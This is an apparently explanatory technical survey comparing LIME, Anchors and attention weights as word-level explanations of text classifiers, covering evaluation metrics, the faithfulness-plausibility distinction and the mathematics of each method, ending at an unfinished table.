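# LIME and Anchors versus attention weights as explanations of text classifiers

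## The comparison and the ways to score it

Text classification sorts texts into a fixed set of categories. For example, a sentiment classifier labels a film review positive or negative, and a topic classifier files a news story under sport or business. A classifier for natural language inference takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Most of the classifiers in this literature are neural networks. They turn each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a list of numbers, combine those lists over many steps, and output a probability for each label, with no indication of which words the label depended on.

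A classifier can reach high accuracy for bad reasons, so developers have good reason to want to know which words it relies on. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly. When they looked for the words behind one of its predictions, they found "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from message headers and had no connection to religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a pattern specific to the dataset that would be useless on other text.

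A list like that is a word-level explanation. An explainer is any method that scores or selects the input words behind one prediction, and explainers for text fall into two families.

Post-hoc explainers query a trained model or use its gradients (the rates at which the output changes as the input changes). LIME, the method that exposed the newsgroup classifier, deletes words from the text at random and fits a small linear model to the resulting changes in the output. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced a companion method of the same name, which searches for a small set of words that, with high probability, keeps the prediction the same when other words change. Both methods need only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so they apply to any classifier.

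The other family takes its explanation from inside the model. Many neural classifiers contain an attention mechanism, which averages the token representations using a non-negative weight for each token, called its attention weight. The model already computes these weights, so using them as an explanation takes almost no extra computation. Thorne, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference*, found that explaining one pair of sentences took 0.01 seconds with attention, 10 seconds with Anchors and 64 seconds with LIME. At that rate, a million LIME explanations would take about two years on the same single processor thread.

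Attention also seems to have an advantage in principle over methods that probe the model from outside, because it takes part in making the decision it is used to explain. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, class it as an intrinsic method, meaning that the model's architecture helps provide the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against assuming that this advantage is real. In their view, "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking, and attention has to pass the same tests as LIME.

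The choice of family matters because the two often pick different words. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, ran several explainers on one sentiment prediction. All of them gave "questionable" a large weight, but only the attention weights ranked "popular" highest, whether averaged over the model's parallel attention heads or taken at their maximum. LIME also marked some words as evidence against the prediction, which attention weights cannot do because they are never negative. Such disagreement extends well beyond attention. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. They add that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions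 about which method is best.

Do LIME and Anchors choose better words than attention does? And by which measure?

### The four parts of a test

Most experiments on this question have the same structure. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, describe a version of it as a communication game in which a classifier makes a prediction, an explainer passes on a few words from the text, and a "layperson", human or machine, tries to recover the prediction from those words alone. The experiments are easier to compare when split into four parts: the explainer, the rule that uses its scores to choose words, the model that reads the chosen words, and the target against which the experimenter scores the result. Two experiments can use the same explainers on the same classifier and still be different tests if they differ in any of the other three parts.

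The rule for selecting words from their scores deserves more discussion than it gets. The most common rule is top k, which ranks the words by score and keeps the first k. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) kept ten words from film reviews that averaged 231 words. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which annotators had marked the supporting text, set k for each dataset to the average number of tokens that people marked. Thorne and colleagues instead rescaled the attention weights and kept every token above a threshold, so the number of chosen words varied between sentences.

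Some explainers, such as Anchors, return a set of words, so there is no selection rule to apply and an experimenter cannot simply take the top ten. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) illustrates the contrast with LIME on simple classifiers whose workings are fully known. When a logistic model relied heavily on a single word, LIME gave that word a large weight and the others small ones, while Anchors returned only that word. Some forms of attention also produce a set. Ordinary attention gives every token some weight, but Treviso and Martins trained classifiers with sparse variants that assign exactly zero to many tokens, and they took the tokens with non-zero weight as the explanation. They treat top-k attention and sparse attention as different kinds of explainer, which is one reason a verdict on "attention" needs to name the version.

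The reading model may be the original classifier, with the unchosen words blanked out, or a new model that learns to predict from the chosen words only. For the new model, Treviso and Martins deliberately used a simple linear bag-of-words classifier, since a more powerful one could do well even with bad explanations. A person may also take the model's place. Chen and colleagues showed crowdworkers the ten chosen words and asked for the sentiment of the review. Tests that compare the chosen words directly with words that people marked need no reading model.

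### Three meanings of accuracy

The target is where most of the confusion sits, because papers use the word "accuracy" for scores against three different targets.

*Agreement with the correct label* is ordinary accuracy, the share of texts for which the output matches the label in the dataset.

*Agreement with the classifier's own prediction* measures how often the reader gives the same label as the classifier gave on the full text, even if that label is wrong. Chen and colleagues call this post-hoc accuracy when the reader is the original classifier, and Treviso and Martins call it the communication success rate when the reader is a separate model or a person.

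*Overlap with human highlights* compares the chosen words with the words that annotators marked as justifying the label. It has two components. Precision is the share of chosen words that the annotators also marked, and recall is the share of marked words that the explainer also chose. The F1 score combines them as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only if both components are high. Explainers that choose too much do badly on precision, and those that choose too little do badly on recall. The balance is imperfect, though. In the data that Thorne and colleagues used, an explainer that selected every word of the hypothesis would have a precision of 35.2% and a recall of 100%, and so an F1 of about 52% without having explained anything. Overlap scores need a trivial baseline like this beside them. They also depend on the rule for choosing words, and for that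 reason DeYoung and colleagues report a further score for explainers that rank words, the area under the precision-recall curve, which sweeps the cutoff through all its values.

An invented nine-word review illustrates the differences: "Brilliant cast, gorgeous sets, and still it bored me." The correct label is negative, but the classifier returns "positive" with probability 0.80. Annotators marked "still", "bored" and "me". Explainers A, B and C each choose two words, and the original classifier then classifies each pair on its own.

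| Explainer | Chosen words | Probability of "positive" from those words | Matches the correct label (negative) | Matches the classifier's prediction (positive) | F1 against human highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | brilliant, gorgeous | 0.97 | no | yes | 0 |
| B | still, bored | 0.10 | yes | no | 0.8 |
| C | and, it | 0.45 | yes | no | 0 |

Explainer B has a precision of 2/2 and a recall of 2/3, which gives an F1 of 0.8. It picked words a human reader would point to, and scoring by either the correct label or the highlights would rank it first. Explainer A scores zero on both measures, even though its words help account for the output "positive" and B's do not. Explainer C matches the correct label by luck, because a classifier given two function words must still return a label, and here the predicted probability happened to fall on the correct side of one half.

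Over a whole test set, agreement with the classifier's prediction and agreement with the correct label can differ by at most the classifier's error rate, because the prediction and the label are the same whenever the classifier is right. Chen and colleagues used a classifier that was right on 90% of test reviews, so the two scores can differ by at most ten percentage points. The natural language inference model of Thorne and colleagues was about 81% accurate, so the limit is roughly nineteen points. Differences between explainers can easily be smaller than these limits. Overlap with human highlights is not bound to the other two scores in this way.

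*Learning to Explain* also uses "accuracy" in different senses. The classifier's test accuracy is 90%. The explainer's post-hoc accuracy is also just over 90%, by coincidence, but it measures something different. The "human accuracy" of 84.4% is the rate at which crowdworkers, given ten words, chose the classifier's label. Neither post-hoc accuracy nor human accuracy depends on whether the classifier's label was correct.

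Specialists do confuse these measures. Thorne and colleagues state in their abstract that attention "does not reach the same accuracy" as LIME and Anchors, but they measured precision, recall and F1 against human highlights. Lopardo and colleagues later summarised the experiment as making predictions from the selected words and evaluating the accuracy of those predictions, a test that Thorne and colleagues did not run. The abstract's wording makes the mistake understandable, but someone who read only the summary would take a finding about resemblance to human highlights as evidence of predictive power.

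### Faithful and plausible explanations

The choice of target depends on what an explanation is for. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. The word "Posting" was a faithful explanation of the newsgroup classifier, as far as anyone can tell, but no annotator would have marked it as evidence of atheism. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false explanation, and who takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

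Overlap with human highlights measures plausibility. DeYoung and colleagues state that this overlap does not show whether the model relied on those words. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, agree, but defend the measure on the narrower ground that explanations resembling human ones are probably easier for users to follow.

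Agreement between the reader's prediction and the classifier's is evidence about faithfulness, most directly when the reader is the original classifier. Two related scores use changes in the predicted probability. Sufficiency measures the change when the experimenter keeps only the chosen words, and comprehensiveness measures the change when the experimenter removes them. Agreement is weaker evidence about faithfulness when the reader is a new model or a person, since either may recover the prediction from words that the classifier never used. Treviso and Martins treat success in their game as a criterion for an explanation's plausibility.

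The correct label is not a good standard for either property. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using correct labels in any test of faithfulness, because an explainer should work on wrong predictions as well as right ones, and because labels bring in human ideas of what the model should have done. Atanasova and colleagues still use them when they measure faithfulness by masking the highest-scored words, a tenth of the text at a time, and recording the drop in task performance against the correct labels. This test detects whether the masked words mattered to the model, but it gives the explainer no credit for finding the words that led to an error.

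Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement is no more reliable as a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need one. They illustrate this with a fictional explainer that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would get better at judging the classifier's outputs, even though none of the highlights would accurately explain the model's decisions.

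Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a critic can find a counterexample to every method, including LIME and attention. They ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, and allow that it might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering.

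## How LIME and Anchors choose words

LIME and Anchors both run the classifier on many altered copies of a text. LIME gives every word a weight, while Anchors searches for a small set of words that is enough to keep the label. They can therefore choose different words even when the classifier is a one-line rule.

### LIME for text

Ribeiro and colleagues state LIME as a general recipe. Out of a family of simple models, it picks the model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). Here f is the classifier, L is the error of g on altered copies weighted by their closeness π to the original, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For text, g is a linear model whose inputs record only which words are present, and Ω rules out any g that uses more than K words. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe what the default implementation does with a text containing d distinct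 words:

1. It draws a number s at random between 1 and d, picks s distinct words at random, and deletes every occurrence of each. It repeats this n times (5,000 by default). For copy i, zᵢⱼ is 1 if word j is still there and 0 if not.
2. It runs the classifier on each copy and records yᵢ, the probability of the class under explanation.
3. It gives each copy a weight πᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ² / 2ν²), where Dᵢ is the cosine distance between the copy's list of zeros and ones and the all-ones list of the full text. The bandwidth ν sets how fast the weight falls with distance.
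4. It chooses the coefficients β that minimise Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ². This is a weighted ridge regression, meaning least squares with a penalty on large coefficients.

The weight in step 3 depends only on the share of distinct words deleted, because the cosine distance is 1 − √(1 − s/d). At the default ν = 0.25, a copy missing a tenth of its words gets a weight of 0.98, one missing half gets 0.50, and one missing nine tenths gets 0.02. The ridge penalty makes little difference in practice because its default strength is λ = 1, while the first term sums over thousands of copies.

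LIME outputs a signed coefficient for each distinct word. A positive coefficient means the word's presence tends to raise the probability of the class, and a negative one means it tends to lower it. To keep only K words, Ribeiro and colleagues first select them with the lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then refit their coefficients by least squares. Mardaoui and Garreau leave this selection step out of their analysis.

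Their main result says where the coefficients end up when n is large. Let x be a random copy with weight π, and let zⱼ record whether word j is in it. Write α₀ for the average of π, α₁ for the average of πzⱼ, and α₂ for the average of πzⱼzₖ with two different words. By symmetry, these averages are the same whichever words one picks. The coefficient of word j then approaches

βⱼ = (1/c) × { σ₁ E[π f(x)] + σ₂ E[π zⱼ f(x)] + σ₃ Σₖ≠ⱼ E[π zₖ f(x)] },

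where E is the average over random copies and the constants are

c = (d−1)α₀α₂ − dα₁² + α₀α₁,

σ₁ = −α₁,

σ₂ = [(d−2)α₀α₂ − (d−1)α₁² + α₀α₁] / (α₁ − α₂),

σ₃ = (α₁² − α₀α₂) / (α₁ − α₂).

The formula looks forbidding, but most of it cancels when one subtracts the coefficient of one word from that of another:

βⱼ − βₖ = (E[π zⱼ f(x)] − E[π zₖ f(x)]) / (α₁ − α₂).

In the limit, LIME ranks each word by the classifier's output over the copies of the text that keep that word, giving more weight to lightly edited copies.

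LIME's coefficients are linear in f, so the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. This helps with models such as random forests, which average many small trees. If the classifier checks only for one word, that word gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0. If it checks whether several words are all present, those words get equal coefficients.

LIME also gives sensible results for a linear model. Mardaoui and Garreau consider one that takes TF-IDF values as input. A word's TF-IDF value is its count in the text times a factor that is larger for rarer words, divided by the length of the whole vector. The word's LIME coefficient is then about 1.36 times the product of its model coefficient and its TF-IDF value. The derivation assumes a very large bandwidth, but its predictions agreed well with 100 runs of LIME at the default setting.

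These guarantees apply to simple models. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that when a classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the text being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the user that figure.

### Anchors for text

A linear explanation also doesn't show which other sentences it applies to. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME gives "not" a positive weight in a sentence where it comes before "bad", and a reader might then expect "not" to be positive in other sentences, including one that says "not good". For "This movie is not bad", Anchors returns the set {not, bad}. This anchor applies only when both words are present, in which case the prediction will almost always be positive.

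Three definitions make this exact. The *precision* of a set of words A is the probability that the classifier gives a random altered copy the same label as the original, when every copy must keep the words in A:

prec(A) = P( f(copy) = f(original) | the copy contains A ).

A set of words A is an *anchor* if its precision reaches a threshold τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. Its *coverage* is the probability that a random altered copy contains A when the copy is not forced to include it. No one can compute precision exactly for an arbitrary classifier, so the method requires P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ, with δ = 0.05. Among the sets that qualify, it looks for the one with the highest coverage. The full text always qualifies, because a copy that keeps every word gets the same label, but it is useless as an explanation.

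The number of possible sets doubles with each extra word, so Anchors builds candidates from the bottom up, starting with the empty set and trying each word in turn. To find the most precise candidates with few classifier runs, it uses a bandit algorithm called KL-LUCB. Each sample runs the classifier on one altered copy of the text and scores 1 if the label stays the same and 0 if it changes. KL-LUCB tracks an upper and a lower confidence bound on each candidate's precision. It keeps sampling the current leader and its strongest challenger until the challenger's upper bound is no more than a small tolerance above the leader's lower bound.

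An earlier version of the method, described in *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), kept only the best candidate at each step, so it could not undo a bad early choice. The later version uses a beam search, which keeps the ten best candidates, extends each by one word, and repeats. Once it has found a valid anchor, it discards any candidate with lower coverage, since adding words to a set can only reduce its coverage.

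The 2018 paper describes replacing words outside the candidate set with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words of similar meaning, so that the copies still read as sentences. However, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, found that for text the official code by default replaces each of these words with the placeholder "UNK", independently and with probability one half. The code also offers replacements proposed by the language model BERT. Experiments that use "Anchors" may therefore have used different procedures. The placeholder version, like LIME's deletions, gives the classifier texts unlike those it was trained on.

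The official code also departs from the paper by looking for the shortest set that meets the threshold, because coverage can take a lot of computation and short sets tend to have high coverage anyway. In a typical example from Lopardo and colleagues, the anchor for a restaurant review with a positive prediction is {great, not, bad, fine}, with a precision of 0.97. Its coverage, which they define as the share of reviews in the dataset that contain the whole set, is 12%.

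### One rule, two explanations

One of the transparent classifiers in Lopardo and Garreau's *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* labels a text positive if it contains both "not" and "bad", or both "very" and "good". The invented review "Not bad at all, and the soup was very good" contains both pairs, and each of its ten words occurs once.

LIME might delete "bad", "at" and "was". The copy still has "very" and "good", so the output is 1, and with three of ten words gone its weight is 0.81. Another copy might lose "not" and "very". Neither half of the rule then holds, so the output is 0, and the copy's weight is 0.91. According to Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas, as the number of copies grows, the coefficients approach about 0.34 for each of "not", "bad", "very" and "good", and about 0.02 for each of the other six words. The four words with large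 coefficients are exactly those in the rule, but the coefficients don't show how the words pair up.

For Anchors, the relevant quantity is the precision of each candidate set. With placeholder replacement, each word outside the set is kept with probability 1/2, so the precision is easy to calculate by hand. If only "good" is fixed, the prediction fails when "very" is missing and at least one of "not" and "bad" is also missing. This happens with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.375, so the precision is 0.625. The table gives the precision values for this review and for a version that says "very very very very good".

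| Words kept | Precision, "very" once | Precision, "very" four times |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| not | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| good | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| not, good | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| not, bad | 1 | 1 |
| very, good | 1 | 1 |

No single word in the original review is enough, but two pairs of words reach a precision of 1. Both pairs have the same coverage, so chance determines which one Anchors returns. The user sees only that half of the rule and doesn't learn that the other half exists.

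In the version with four copies of "very", the shortest anchor becomes {good}. Anchors replaces each occurrence separately, so at least one "very" almost always survives, and the precision of "good" on its own rises to 0.953, just over the threshold. The classifier has not changed, and "very" is still as necessary to its half of the rule as before. LIME's limit coefficients also stay the same, because LIME deletes all copies of a word together.

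Lopardo and Garreau observed this effect in the official code. With the simpler rule "very and good", the theory predicts that "very" drops out of the anchor when the number of copies rises from four to five, since 1 − 1/2⁴ is below 0.95 and 1 − 1/2⁵ is above it. Over 100 runs on a short review, "very" mostly appeared in the anchor with four copies and mostly vanished with five. They consider this undesirable, particularly because the user can't control where the change occurs.

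An anchor can correctly omit words that the classifier uses. If the rule is "not and bad, or good", then "good" is enough for the prediction, and Anchors returns only that word. It would return the same anchor for a classifier that checks only for "good". LIME distinguishes the two classifiers. On the ten-word review, its limit coefficients for the first are about 0.55 for "good" and 0.21 each for "not" and "bad", while for the second they are 1 for "good" and 0 for the rest. Anchors gives a correct and very short answer to a user who wants to know what is sufficient for the prediction, but LIME is better here for finding every word the classifier uses.

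### Anchors on linear classifiers

Linear text classifiers are a more common baseline than simple rules. Such a classifier predicts positive when λ₀ + Σⱼ λⱼvⱼmⱼ > 0, where mⱼ is the number of times word j occurs, vⱼ is a factor that makes rare words count for more, λⱼ is the learned coefficient, and λ₀ is a constant. Lopardo and colleagues prove how Anchors behaves on this kind of classifier if it searches exhaustively. This idealised version examines every set of words, keeps those with a precision of at least 0.95, and picks the most precise of the shortest sets that remain.

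The argument starts from the random copies. If the anchor contains aⱼ of the mⱼ occurrences of a word, the number that survive is aⱼ plus the number of heads in mⱼ − aⱼ coin tosses. The classifier's score on a copy is then a sum of many independent random terms, which is approximately normal in a text with many distinct words. The precision is therefore close to 1 − Φ(L(A)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and

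L(A) = −[λ₀ + ½ Σⱼ λⱼvⱼ(mⱼ + aⱼ)] / √(¼ Σⱼ λⱼ²vⱼ²(mⱼ − aⱼ)).

The error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√d and applies to anchors that cover at most half the text. Fixing a word raises the average score if its coefficient is positive and lowers the score if it is negative.

Lopardo and colleagues prove that the chosen anchor contains only words with positive coefficients, provided that this approximation replaces the true precision and λ₀ is not too negative. These words enter the anchor in descending order of λⱼvⱼ until the precision reaches the threshold. They also prove, for a wider class of models, that the exhaustive version of Anchors never includes a word that the classifier ignores.

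For a linear model, Anchors ranks words by λⱼvⱼ, which leaves out the count mⱼ, while LIME's coefficient includes the count through the TF-IDF value. If one word has λⱼvⱼ = 2 and occurs once, and another has λⱼvⱼ = 1 and occurs three times, the second contributes more to the score of the full text, 3 against 2. LIME ranks the second word first, but Anchors starts with the first word. A comparison on long reviews, where repeated words are common, could therefore find that the methods disagree about a linear model even when both work correctly.

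The official code only partly matches the theory. Lopardo and colleagues trained logistic models on three sets of reviews and compared each anchor with an equally long list of the top words by λⱼvⱼ. They measured the overlap as the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two lists combined. It averaged 0.69 on short restaurant reviews, 0.35 on Yelp reviews and 0.32 on IMDB film reviews. When they kept only reviews that the model classified as positive with a probability below 0.75, the averages rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59.

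When a classifier is confident, Anchors may pick words more or less at random. Confident predictions are hard to overturn, so many different short sets of words meet its threshold. This matters for most practical classifiers, which are confident on a large share of their inputs. In *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau add that the official implementation is not designed to output the best anchor.

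Near a given text, a differentiable neural network behaves roughly like a linear model whose coefficients are its partial derivatives with respect to each word's input value. Lopardo and colleagues therefore conjectured that Anchors would pick the words for which this derivative multiplied by vⱼ is largest, and their experiments gave this some support. In feed-forward networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers, the average overlap between the expected words and those Anchors picked ranged from 0.45 to 0.76 across the three datasets, and was generally higher for less confident classifications. With BERT replacements, the overlap was 0.83 for the smallest network on a sample of 50 restaurant reviews, so the pattern may not depend on the placeholder. All these networks took TF-IDF values as input, which discard word order, so the evidence does not extend directly to classifiers that read words in sequence.

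### Sampling noise and model calls

Both methods rely on randomly altered copies of the text, so two runs on the same text and classifier can return different words. Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant copies get low weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, describes the sampling around an input as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

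The available theory gives no useful guarantee that LIME's coefficients are stable with 5,000 copies, so an experimenter has to check by repeating the run. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the coefficients get close to their limits once the number of copies, n, is large enough. But the n their bound requires grows with the ninth power of d, the number of distinct words, and with e^(10/ν²), where ν is the bandwidth. At the default bandwidth, the second factor alone is e¹⁶⁰, or more than 10⁶⁹. The bound is surely far too pessimistic, since the coefficients in their experiments were much more stable than it implies, even for texts with many distinct words.

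LIME's coefficients depend on the bandwidth no matter how many copies it samples. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and are not satisfied with the default.

Anchors is noisy in a different way, because a small change in an estimate can change the whole set of words. In the four-"very" review, the true precision of {good} is 0.953, and it would take tens of thousands of copies to establish with 95% confidence that this exceeds 0.95. A fifth "very" would raise the precision to 0.977, and a few hundred copies would be enough. In practice, searches stop well short of certainty and sometimes return the longer set.

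Anchors can also include irrelevant words. Lopardo and colleagues gave a logistic model a coefficient of zero for "indie" and ran the official code 100 times on one text. "Indie" still appeared in four of the ten most frequent anchors. But when they ran Anchors ten times on each restaurant review with a ten-layer network, the overlap with the predicted words did not vary for half of the reviews. The instability is concentrated in some texts, so an average over a test set will hide it.

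LIME calls the classifier n times per explanation, whatever the length of the text, and an experimenter can set n in advance. Anchors makes as many calls as its search requires. In a text of 100 different words, it first compares the 100 single words. If it carries ten of them forward, it has 945 different pairs to sample in the next round. It needs many more samples to separate candidates with nearly equal precision, unless the user accepts a looser tolerance. According to the documentation of Alibi, a software library that includes Anchors, a higher precision threshold, a larger sampling batch and a wider beam all increase the computation.

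### Turning the outputs into chosen words

LIME's coefficients can be positive or negative, which complicates the choice of where to cut its ranking. Ranking by absolute value may select words that count against the prediction, and a reader given those words could infer the wrong label. Keeping only positive coefficients avoids this but omits the evidence against the prediction. LIME also gives a repeated word such as "very" one score for the whole text, whereas Anchors and attention treat each occurrence separately. A limit of ten words can therefore mean ten distinct words with all their repetitions or ten positions in the text.

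Anchors gives short sets of words for easy predictions, but can need very long ones for predictions close to the decision boundary. According to the Alibi documentation, the set can also be empty when almost any change to the text leaves the label unchanged. An experimenter then has no words to pass to a reading model, and needs a rule for such cases before comparing scores.

Lopardo and Garreau compared the two methods on logistic models, where the true contribution of each word is known. They cut LIME's ranking to the length of the anchor, so that both methods gave the same number of words, and measured the overlap with an equally long list of the most important words. The average overlap for Anchors was 0.67 on restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp and 0.22 on IMDB, and LIME did better. The comparison favours LIME by design, as Lopardo and Garreau more or less acknowledge, because an anchor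 is meant to be sufficient for the prediction and need not contain the most important words.

Words that are sufficient in this sense may still not produce the prediction on their own. Post-hoc accuracy depends only on the chosen words, whereas Anchors' precision is an average over copies of the text in which, with the default settings, about half of the other words remain. In the review with four copies of "very", {good} passes the 0.95 threshold, but a text containing only "good" fails the rule, so the prediction changes.

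LIME can fail the same test for a different reason. It gives "not", "bad", "very" and "good" equal coefficients, so their order depends on sampling noise. If the experimenter keeps two words, only two of the six possible pairs satisfy the rule, but any three of the four words would satisfy it. LIME's score on this text therefore depends on whether the experimenter keeps two words or three.

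## What attention weights show and what they leave out

LIME and Anchors need many runs of the classifier, while attention gives every token a weight in a single run. Turning those weights into one score per word is simple in some architectures but requires several arbitrary choices in others.

### From attention to one score per word

A recurrent classifier reads the text one token at a time and updates a running summary as it goes. A bidirectional LSTM, the usual recurrent model in this literature, reads the text in both directions and joins the two summaries at each token into a vector hₜ. The attention layer computes a raw score aₜ from each hₜ and converts the scores into weights:

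αₜ = exp(aₜ) / Σᵤ exp(aᵤ).

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The classifier uses them to average the vectors hₜ, and predicts the label from the average. The explanation is the list of weights, one per token. For sentence pairs, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) uses a model that computes attention over each sentence separately. The weights add up to 1 within each sentence, so a word in a short hypothesis tends to get a larger weight than a word in a long premise.

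Each attention weight applies to a position in the text, and the vector at that position contains information about the neighbouring words. In "the food was not good", the vector at "good" can reflect the effect of "not", so a large weight there doesn't show which of the two words mattered. Neely and colleagues accept that these weights are not faithful scores for single tokens, and use them only because methods for tracing attention back to the input words were still new.

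Attention is more complicated in a transformer, where every token attends to every other token in several parallel "heads" in each layer. Each head produces a square table of weights, with one row for each attending token. Classifiers such as BERT put a special classification token at the start of the text and predict the label from its final vector, so explanations normally use that token's row. The standard BERT model has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so there are 144 such rows for one text.

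Two common ways of combining K heads are the mean and the maximum:

mean: (1/K) Σᵢ αₜ⁽ⁱ⁾,  maximum: maxᵢ αₜ⁽ⁱ⁾,

where αₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the weight of token t in head i. They can rank words differently. Suppose one head gives three words the weights 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and a second head gives them 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35. The means are 0.375, 0.425 and 0.20, so the second word comes first. The maxima are 0.70, 0.60 and 0.35, so the first word does.

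Researchers must also choose how to handle the layers. In *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, Lai, Cai and Tan used only BERT's final layer and averaged its 12 heads. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so they then combined the weights of the pieces, and averaged over repeated occurrences of a word. Neely and colleagues used attention rollout, which multiplies the attention tables of successive layers to estimate how much of each input token reaches the classification token. Rollout assumes that attention weights alone determine how tokens mix between layers. An experiment on "BERT's attention" could use any of these versions, and none can give a word a negative score.

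### What the weights miss in a one-layer transformer

Lopardo and colleagues studied a transformer small enough that they could write its explanations as formulas. With a single head, it works as follows:

1. It represents token t by a vector eₜ, the sum of a vector for the word and a vector for its position.
2. It computes a key kₜ = W_k eₜ and a value vₜ = W_v eₜ, where W_k and W_v are learned matrices. The classification token supplies a vector q, called the query.
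3. The raw attention score is aₜ = qᵀkₜ / √m, where m is the length of the key vectors. The weights αₜ follow from the same formula as before.
4. The output is f(x) = W_ℓ Σₜ αₜvₜ, where W_ℓ is the final linear layer. The text counts as positive if f(x) > 0.

The model pads short texts with a placeholder token up to a fixed window of N positions (256 in the experiments), and these positions receive attention too. When the model has several heads, it averages their outputs.

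Write rₜ = W_ℓvₜ for the effect of token t's value vector on the output. Because the last layer is linear, the output is simply

f(x) = Σₜ αₜrₜ.

Each token adds αₜrₜ to the score, so the attention weight αₜ is only one of two factors in the token's contribution. A token with a large weight adds nothing if rₜ is zero, and lowers the score for the positive class if rₜ is negative.

The first of the paper's two theorems gives the gradient of the output with respect to eₜ. For one head it can be written as

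∇f = αₜ W_vᵀW_ℓᵀ + (αₜ / √m) (rₜ − f(x)) W_kᵀq.

The first term is the effect of a small change in eₜ through the token's value. The second is its effect through how much attention the token gets. More attention to token t means less for the others, so the second effect matters only if rₜ differs from the current output f(x), which is the weighted average of all the r's.

Both terms contain αₜ, which explains why gradients and attention weights correlate to some extent in this model. But the gradient also contains W_v and W_ℓ, which attention weights leave out. The gradient is a vector, and explainers reduce it to one number in several ways. One takes its length, which again can't be negative. Gradient times input takes its dot product with eₜ, which in this model gives αₜ[rₜ + aₜ(rₜ − f(x))] and can have either sign.

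The second theorem concerns LIME, which in this setting replaces deleted words with the placeholder. Let r⁰ₜ be the effect of the placeholder's value vector at position t, and let α⁰ₜ be the attention that position t would get if every position held the placeholder. For one head, LIME's coefficient for word j is then approximately

βⱼ ≈ (3/2) Σ (αₜrₜ − α⁰ₜr⁰ₜ),

where the sum runs over the positions at which word j occurs. With several heads, one averages this quantity over heads. LIME's coefficient therefore depends on attention times the value's effect, minus the same product for the placeholder. If the two products are equal, the coefficient is close to zero even for a word that gets a lot of attention. Lopardo and colleagues consider this sensible, but conclude that the choice of placeholder needs care.

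The theorem assumes that the values and the exponentiated attention scores stay within fixed bounds, and that the text length grows more slowly than the window, as N^ε with ε between 0 and 1. Its published error term is O(N^((2−ε)∨3/2)), where ∨ means the larger of the two numbers. That can't be right, because the error would grow with the window while the coefficients shrink roughly as 1/N. The proof in the appendix has error terms of order N^(−3/2) and N^(ε−2), so the printed theorem is missing a minus sign.

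The factor 3/2 also appears to be a mistake. Suppose that every position gets equal attention whatever it contains, and that the placeholder has no effect on the output. The output is then exactly the sum of αₜrₜ over the words still present, and LIME's regression recovers αₜrₜ without the 3/2. The extra factor comes from a step in the proof that treats every number of deletions as equally likely even when word j has survived, although a word is more likely to survive when LIME deletes few words. The factor is the same for every word, so it doesn't change the ranking or the theorem's main message.

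### A three-word example

If the invented review "Slow but superb" has no padding and its exponentiated attention scores are 2, 5 and 3, which add up to 10, the weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The placeholder has an exponentiated score of 3 and no effect on the output. The last column gives LIME's coefficients for its default sampling and bandwidth, in the limit of infinitely many copies.

| Word | Attention αₜ | Effect of value rₜ | Contribution αₜrₜ | Theorem's formula | LIME, calculated directly |
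|---|---|---|---|---|---|
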